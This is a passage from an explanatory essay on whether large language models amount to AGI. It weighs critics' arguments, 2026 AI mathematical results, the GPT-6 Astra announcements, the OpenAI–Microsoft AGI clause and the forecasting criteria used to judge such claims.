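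A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. Most of the work was in getting such a program to the level of a good human player, and getting it well beyond that took little more than additional training. He therefore expects a brain-like system to look useless for a long time. He guesses that once it can do anything impressive, superintelligence will be zero to 30 person-years of research away. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of research in two years. He also guesses that training the system might take one gaming graphics card instead of a data center, so the first one could come from a group whose papers few people had read.

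The brain proves that a very different learning algorithm exists, but not that the algorithm is easy to improve once found, or that LLMs can't reach the same abilities another way. AlphaZero could also play millions of games under fixed rules and find out immediately who had won, an advantage that no brain-like system would have in business. Byrnes presents his figures as guesses, and they should be treated as guesses.

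Byrnes gives a more specific argument in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines an LLM trained on text with all linear algebra removed. The LLM is then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window and asked a question that goes beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the LLM will fail.

An LLM produces each word by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors from a textbook, it would first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Each of these takes some layers, and it would run out of layers before it understood eigenvectors. It would start the next word at the first layer with the same weights, so it would understand the textbook no better than before. A student can come to understand the textbook because her brain changes over several weeks of study.

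One reply in the discussion is that the model could explain matrices to itself in notes and then build on the explanation, because each word it writes carries some of the result of its last layers back to the first. Byrnes answers that the textbooks are already full of explanations. His opponent suggests that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that, unlike those in textbooks, suit its own early layers.

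Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes relied on indirect evidence. For example, he said mathematicians thought LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frames.

### LeCun's child and Sutton's agent

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers LLMs a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at a startup called AMI Labs. These systems learn to predict how their actions will affect the physical world.

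LeCun's main argument is about data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("Training on text alone will never bring AI to human-level intelligence") gives his arithmetic, from an interview clip that was circulating in November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each, which makes 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

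16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen at least as much data as the largest models have read, and LeCun concludes that text alone can't be enough.

The comparison doesn't establish much. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from one second to the next, so there may be much less to learn from a terabyte of visual data than from a terabyte of text. People blind from birth develop general intelligence without receiving any of these 115 terabytes. Leading models also no longer train on text alone.

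Chen and colleagues also cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Conner objects that Hawking was still an embodied human. He had two decades of ordinary physical life before his illness, so his case shows that a mind can do without much movement later on, but not that it could have developed without any.

LeCun also argues from results. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) ("The next AI must understand the real world") reports his remarks in Seoul on October 12. He said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He explained that LLMs do well at mathematics and programming because those involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is harder to predict.

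Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning and also won the Turing Award, wants a different replacement for LLMs. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* ("Static data has hit its ceiling; the next AI will rely on experience") (金, 2026) reports his speech in Shanghai on July 17. Sutton defines intelligence as achieving goals by adapting one's behavior. He said LLMs learn to act like people but have no goals or rewards, so they can't tell whether what they say is true or discover knowledge for themselves.

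That month he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to start Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes Oak Lab's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says LLMs amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He told another audience in Shanghai that AGI might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* ("AI should evolve on its own, like a baby").

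Sutton's description fits the first stage of training better than it fits current models, which also go through a lot of reinforcement learning with rewards. He can reply that this learning stops when a model is released, whereas his agents would keep learning.

The critics also disagree about what should come next. Sutton called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He thinks a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" The critics' agreement that LLMs fall short deserves some weight, since they reach it for different reasons. But none of them has yet built a system that does what they say LLMs can't.

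### Changing a language model piece by piece

A third possibility is that developers keep altering LLMs, as they have for years, until the name no longer fits. Models that once only continued text now also reason at length, take in images, use tools and summarize their own long conversations, but people still call them language models. Byrnes's claims about what LLMs will never do also cover models with most of these additions.

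The next piece might be a way for a model to keep what it learns. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* points to work by the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, and a comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that nobody can turn the later training of LLMs into it. If he is wrong, continual learning could arrive as one more update to an LLM.

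Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even a completely new design might not cause much of a break. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years has this chance of lasting at least s more:

t ÷ (t + s)

The transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, dates from 2017, so t is nine years. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for an equally important idea is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the idea comes within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within a little over five years.

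The rule's only input about AI is one date, so these numbers serve only to correct the assumption that a new paradigm must be far off. His more interesting point is that large companies won't bet on another design while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, they would use their existing data centers to try alternatives that had already been proposed, and continue from roughly where LLMs had stopped. Outsiders might notice only a few months of slow progress. Byrnes expects the opposite, because he thinks the new design will need so little computing power that a small group could develop it first.

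The three views put the line in different places, and different evidence would count against each.

| View | Where the line falls | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are already AGI | In the past, without general notice | Ordinary mental tasks that LLMs go on failing for years |
| AGI needs another design | Ahead, in how the system is built, and perhaps in a sudden jump | An LLM that runs large projects on its own and masters new fields as it goes |
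| LLMs change piece by piece | Nowhere in particular | A separate design that overtakes LLMs within a year or two |

### What the mathematics of 2026 does to each view

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbors at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, each such point has 12 others at that distance, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total is about 6n. Still finer grids raise the multiple, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The disproof shows that some arrangements exceed this bound. Nine outside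 mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann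 hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November.

These results weaken the parrot objection. When Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical successes, they were referring to a few Erdős problems from early in the year. They argued that the models had quickly searched and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. That was a fair explanation for those problems, but it doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had certainly worked on, or a construction that a specialist calls completely new.

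Sutton's claim that LLMs can't discover knowledge was already hard to maintain when he made it, two months after the unit distance result. He could partly defend it by arguing that mathematics offers something close to the rewards he wants, because software can check many proofs. In his speech he cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from such checks, as support for his approach. On this reading, the results support learning from experience, which can go surprisingly far when it starts from a language model.

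These results undercut some of Byrnes's supporting evidence but not his main prediction. Two of them are counterexamples, and finding a strange object within an existing theory is different from inventing the theory. Moshkovitz's remark is harder to dismiss. The linear algebra experiment remains untried, because these models had read nearly all existing mathematics before they started. None of them has founded a billion-dollar company either. The results count more strongly against his expectation that LLMs will help find the next paradigm only as a search engine would. He had used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it.

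LLMs' success in mathematics mostly doesn't affect LeCun's position, because he expects them to be good at it. For the same reason, no mathematical result can support his position. His predictions are about driving, robots and physical common sense, so evidence from those areas would test them better.

The view that LLMs are already AGI is now stronger in one respect. Chen and colleagues had placed revolutionary discovery in a third tier that LLMs did not need to reach to count as AGI, and LLMs have now arguably reached it in mathematics. But the same results show how little the label explains about what a system can do. If the models of 2023 and February 2026 were all AGI, then the term covers both systems that stumbled over sums and systems that settle famous conjectures, and the largest change in ability so far came after AGI had already been reached.

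The piece-by-piece view is the easiest to reconcile with all of this, partly because it rules out so little. It would be weakened if a brain-like system suddenly overtook the language models, but so far none has. It also fits how these systems developed, since developers added long reasoning, reinforcement learning and proof checkers to a network that began by predicting text. OpenAI used an internal model for the unit distance problem, and nobody outside the company can tell from the proof how much of that model was still a language model.

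## GPT-6 Astra and the problem of declaring AGI

Outsiders often can't tell what is inside a company's model, but the company's leaders can still announce that it is AGI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, more or less did this with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, writing of Astra that AGI had arrived. Their statements made headlines but didn't settle whether it had, which is a particular problem for contracts and forecasts that depend on the date AGI arrives.

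### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but he had qualified the claim heavily. Fried reports that when reporters asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model." Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He added that he had originally predicted one big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

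Brockman was even less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. He and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman thought that as long as a system can learn from its users and adapt to them, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes is a detail.

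Some coverage dropped these qualifications, including The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The headline fairly reports Brockman's personal view, since AGI Society quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left users to decide for themselves, and OpenAI's written announcement of Astra listed benchmark scores without calling the model AGI.

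Huang's statement had no such qualifications. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra with reaching AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

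Huang had already announced AGI in March. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument over what he meant. According to R&D World, his standard then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra could not have brought it in September unless Huang had since adopted a stricter standard, and he didn't state one.

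### Support and objections

The claim had some support beyond benchmark scores. Huxiu describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, used Astra to make a website where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria as it might have looked in 250 BC, read the scrolls and compare rival theories of the library's decline. The project involved programming, historical research, design and storytelling. Huxiu argues that earlier models could do each of these but couldn't combine them into a finished product.

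Another example concerns judgment. In an OpenAI demonstration, someone changing careers asked for a job-search website. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered one. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into, as a good employee probably would have.

However, Huxiu notes that nearly all the favorable examples came from people who had early access to Astra or worked with OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, made a similar complaint in a reaction reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He wrote that enthusiasts had seen Astra early and skeptics hadn't, and that such first impressions often fade.

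Marcus was harsher about Huang. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since OpenAI is a major customer. That incentive is a good reason to give his word little weight, but it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

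Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, confidently predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was probably right, because even Astra's successor gave inconsistent answers to elementary questions in November. But he was judging Astra by whether it matched every human cognitive ability, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI use.

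Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work," but what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans," without specifying which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. Johnson concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI because there is no stable definition to measure it against. By the same argument, no one could show that it isn't AGI, so the argument supports suspending judgment more than denial.

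TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI also left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch results. That score was among the more relevant ones OpenAI could have published, since its charter defines AGI by economic work.

### Astra and the proposed tests

On September 10 the AGI Society, which is linked to the research conferences on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with the tests researchers have proposed. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Its main finding was that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

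The proposals differ widely. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra could not attempt this without a body. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. A language model might pass too easily, because nobody can explain in detail how it produces anything it writes.

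Evidence for many of the tests was missing or indirect. The AGI Society's entries for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test rely on earlier GPT models. This fits poorly with the Society's own warning that the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count as Astra's work because it came from a stronger internal model. Turing test results also don't always carry over to newer models. GPT-5 had a lower win rate in its longer games than GPT-4.5 had in the short ones.

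The comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They bet, at odds of 10 to 1, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. They treat success at eight tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The table paraphrases the tasks and adds a rough judgment of which people could do each one.

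| Task | People who could do it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, summarize it and explain the characters' motives | Most adults |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Most adults who read novels |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | Many adults |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Most adults, with some patience |
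| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Very few programmers |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Very few writers |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | Very few writers |
| Make a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Very few scientists |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check | Some mathematicians |

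By this count a typical adult could do about four of the ten. If an AI failed only the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, it would score seven and Brundage would lose the bet. For him to win, an AI has to match the very best people in at least one of those fields. For this reason Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which compares AI with a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence.

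The charge is fair if failing the bet is supposed to show that a system isn't AGI. Marcus and Brundage's standard works better for showing that a system is AGI, since one that did eight of these things would convince almost everyone. Marcus's complaint that Huang offered no definition doesn't depend on the ten tasks.

In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of these tasks. But Astra had already learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had used it to formalize the Navier–Stokes proof. Whether these results count as success depends on how the bet's judges interpret "almost any" game and "arbitrary" proofs.

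### Why the announcements didn't produce agreement

People can agree quickly about a claim when they know how to check it. Huxiu reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved math problems. The mathematician who maintained the list of problems pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature, and the post was removed. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems on August 1, 2026, it published 249 pages of manuscript along with proofs that a computer could verify step by step.

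Mathematicians could correct the first claim and check the second because they agree on what counts as a solution. Nobody could correct or check Brockman's statement in the same way. Someone who doubted it could look at the same Astra scores Brockman had seen and still not know which score would have changed either of their minds.

OpenAI's leaders didn't agree. Huxiu reports that about a week before the briefing, Sam Altman told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. All three presumably had access to the same internal results, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

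Huxiu takes the disagreement as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because the dispute would disappear if a system had crossed the threshold. That would be a good argument if everyone used the same threshold. But a system could reach the level that Morris and colleagues call Competent and still fall far short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. People who use different standards would still disagree about whether it was AGI, however well they understood the system.

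The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area as a destination. The name is clear enough from far away that someone driving from New York can set off without deciding exactly where the Bay Area begins. It becomes vague close up, and a driver who has passed Sacramento needs to know whether to go to Oakland or San Jose.

This explains why the term was useful for twenty years and then caused so much trouble. In the early 2000s, "AGI" was precise enough to distinguish an ambitious research program from a chess computer. Now the differences between definitions are at least about as large as the remaining distance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say AGI mean superintelligence, while others are asking whether a machine is conscious. The comparison makes the problem look a little too easy, because a driver can look up an official boundary on a map,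 whereas people would first have to agree on who gets to draw the boundary for AGI.

### Smoke and fire alarms

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, predicted that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He argued that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, but that an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without worrying that they will look foolish.

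He based this on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. When three real students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even after it had made them cough.

If each student had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one student in a group of three would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual rate was three in eight, or 38%. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while watching how the others reacted, so each saw two people who seemed unconcerned.

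He expected that every sign of approaching AGI would be open to dispute, as smoke is, and that some respected experts would always say AGI was far away. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Within months there was a breakthrough on the schemas, though it fell short of 80%.

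Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that Yudkowsky had overstated the importance of fire alarms. People often respond to ambiguous evidence of danger without one. In 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. Embarrassment also may not be the main reason students in the smoke experiment stayed put. Those who stayed tended to say afterwards that they took the smoke for something harmless, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. If they took each other's calm as evidence that they were safe, better information might have helped them as much as an alarm.

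The events of September 2026 support Yudkowsky on the narrower point. A leading company's public announcement reached everyone at once, as an alarm would, but it didn't create common knowledge that AGI had arrived. An alarm works partly because people trust that nobody set it off for commercial gain. Yudkowsky's prediction allowed one exception, an actual running AGI, but if Astra is an AGI, even that was not enough. Grace's reply still matters for what people should do next, because governments and companies can respond to particular abilities, such as Astra's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, without first agreeing on whether to call the model an AGI.

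Technologies with a clearer definition than AGI have also gone unrecognized for a while. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but many people doubted the reports until Wilbur Wright gave public demonstrations in France in 1908, which ended the argument because everyone knew what flying looked like.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in 2023. In return it received rights to use OpenAI's models in its own products, but the contract excluded AGI from those rights.

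The clause came from OpenAI's founding aim of developing AGI for the benefit of all humanity. The reasoning was that AGI would be too important to belong to one company. OpenAI said in a description of its structure that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses, which let it profit from OpenAI's work, covered only earlier technology.

OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring AGI, so Microsoft had a strong reason to object. Their lawyers could have argued at length over what the charter's definition means by "most economically valuable work."

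The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, which Huxiu says required OpenAI's systems to be capable of producing about $100 billion in profit. The figure comes from press reports of the contract, not from announcements by the two companies. Profit is a poor sign of generality, though it is much easier to measure than intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as evidence that it had built AGI. A general system could also earn very little if its owner gave it away or a government restricted it.

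OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. The companies' joint announcement said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also affect less than before, because Microsoft's license to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, revenue sharing would still end, and Microsoft could lose access to confidential research methods before 2030.

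A panel keeps OpenAI from deciding for itself whether it has reached AGI, but the panel still needs a standard to apply. Its members might have disagreed just as other people do, with one asking for economic results and another for efficient learning. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed.

Two months later, in April, an amendment replaced the AGI conditions with fixed dates, according to Huxiu. Microsoft's license runs until 2032 and the revenue sharing until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. This is consistent with Brockman's comment at the September briefing that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

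| Period | What would change Microsoft's rights | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI attains AGI | OpenAI's board |
| From 2023 | Also, reportedly, systems capable of about $100 billion in profit | Not publicly clear |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify it | An independent panel |
| From April 2026 | The dates 2030 and 2032 | Nobody needs to |

Microsoft and OpenAI settled when Microsoft's license ends by choosing a date, 2032, instead of deciding what counts as AGI. This was a sensible business decision, since a date can't be disputed. It also removed the original safeguard, because Microsoft now keeps its license until then even if OpenAI builds something that everyone agrees is AGI.

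### Forecasting questions that need an answer

Forecasters need criteria for AGI that someone can check later. They can't use a fixed date instead, because the date is what they are trying to predict. The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions, one about when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI and one about when they will announce a general AI, which has to meet harder criteria.

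| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every subject of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and 90% on average |
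| Problem solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

Both questions require one unified system to do everything on the list, so a collection of separate programs packaged together doesn't count. In 2024, the forecast for the harder question was 2031.

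These criteria are much more definite than Brockman's or Huang's statements, but a capable system can fail them for reasons unrelated to its ability. The easier question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data that covers much of the internet almost certainly contains more than that, so a model might get every question right and still not qualify. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly could also score below 75% in that subject because the answer key was wrong.

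A developer could also meet the criteria as written without convincing many people. A company that wants to claim the milestone could train a robot for months on the Ferrari kit and very similar ones, give its language model a carefully chosen persona for the Turing test, and connect the two. The system might pass all four parts but be unable to assemble a bookcase, and after three weeks in an office it might still make the same mistakes as on its first day.

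Some forecasters would say that the question has resolved because every condition has been met. Others would say that a language model sending commands to a separate robot controller isn't a unified system, or that training on the kit defeated the purpose of including it. Metaculus's staff would have to decide. They already have to assess whether a Turing test was well designed, which can be difficult. For example, a judge might identify a commercial model by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. The refusal would reflect a rule about the model's behavior, not a limit on its intelligence.

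The Forecasting Research Institute used a broader definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

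These dates are much later than 2031, but the two groups of forecasters don't necessarily disagree, because they were predicting different things. The word "every" accounts for some of the gap. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of beating the professionals in each one by a certain year. If the chances were independent, AI would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of beating them in all 300 by then. The real chances are far from independent, since one advance helps with many jobs, but the last few occupations can still delay the date by years.

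The assumption that it happens this century matters too. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't, a conditional median of 2050 means a 40% chance by then, not 50%. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra and most of the year's mathematical results, so its members might give earlier dates now.

Wording can change forecasts greatly, even when the questions seem to describe the same future. In a study released in 2017, Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put an even chance about 45 years away. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their answers put an even chance about 120 years away. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. The date in a headline about "when experts expect AGI" could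 have differed by about 75 years depending on which question it used.

Precise criteria are still worth having. They let people settle bets, compare forecasts over time and notice when they were wrong, and they make it harder to change a standard after someone has met it. But anyone who writes a test in advance has to guess which abilities will go together. In 2017 an expert didn't expect AI to score highly on Winograd schemas soon. Language models later did well on them, but this didn't resolve the larger argument. It may be best to report the result for each criterion separately, since knowing that a system passed the programming test but failed the two-hour conversation is more useful than a single date for AGI.

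### Who gains from a declaration

Without an accepted test, who makes the claim and what they stand to gain matter more. Nvidia sells the chips that train these models. If customers believe that 100,000 of its chips produced AGI, they have a reason to buy more, whatever definition Huang has in mind.

Before April 2026, formally declaring AGI could have changed the terms of OpenAI's largest partnership, so its executives had to be careful about using the term. After that, a declaration could attract attention with little contractual risk. Huxiu describes this sequence without inferring a motive from it, which seems right. Brockman may believe what he said, and the companies had many other reasons to revise their contract.

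A company can also have reasons to deny that it has AGI, or to keep the matter vague. Announcing AGI could frighten the public and encourage stricter regulation. Siegler thought it would not ease the growing backlash against AI, and would lead people to expect overnight changes that weren't coming. Information Age reports that Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term." That description lets OpenAI benefit from excitement about AGI without having to defend a definition.

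Critics also have interests. Marcus has a long-standing reputation for skepticism and a public bet with Brundage, who took the other side. Huxiu adds that most of the people who proposed the best-known definitions are trying to build AGI themselves, so they are setting the standard for judging their own work. They are also among the people who know the most about the subject, so ignoring them would be a mistake.

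The most persuasive declarations would therefore come from people who lose something by making them. If Microsoft had agreed under the old contract that OpenAI had reached AGI, it would have given up valuable rights, so its agreement would have been more persuasive than Huang's post. A concession from Marcus on the bet before the end of 2027 would be persuasive for a similar reason. But he would be conceding only that AI can do eight particular things, and other people would still have to decide whether to call that AGI.
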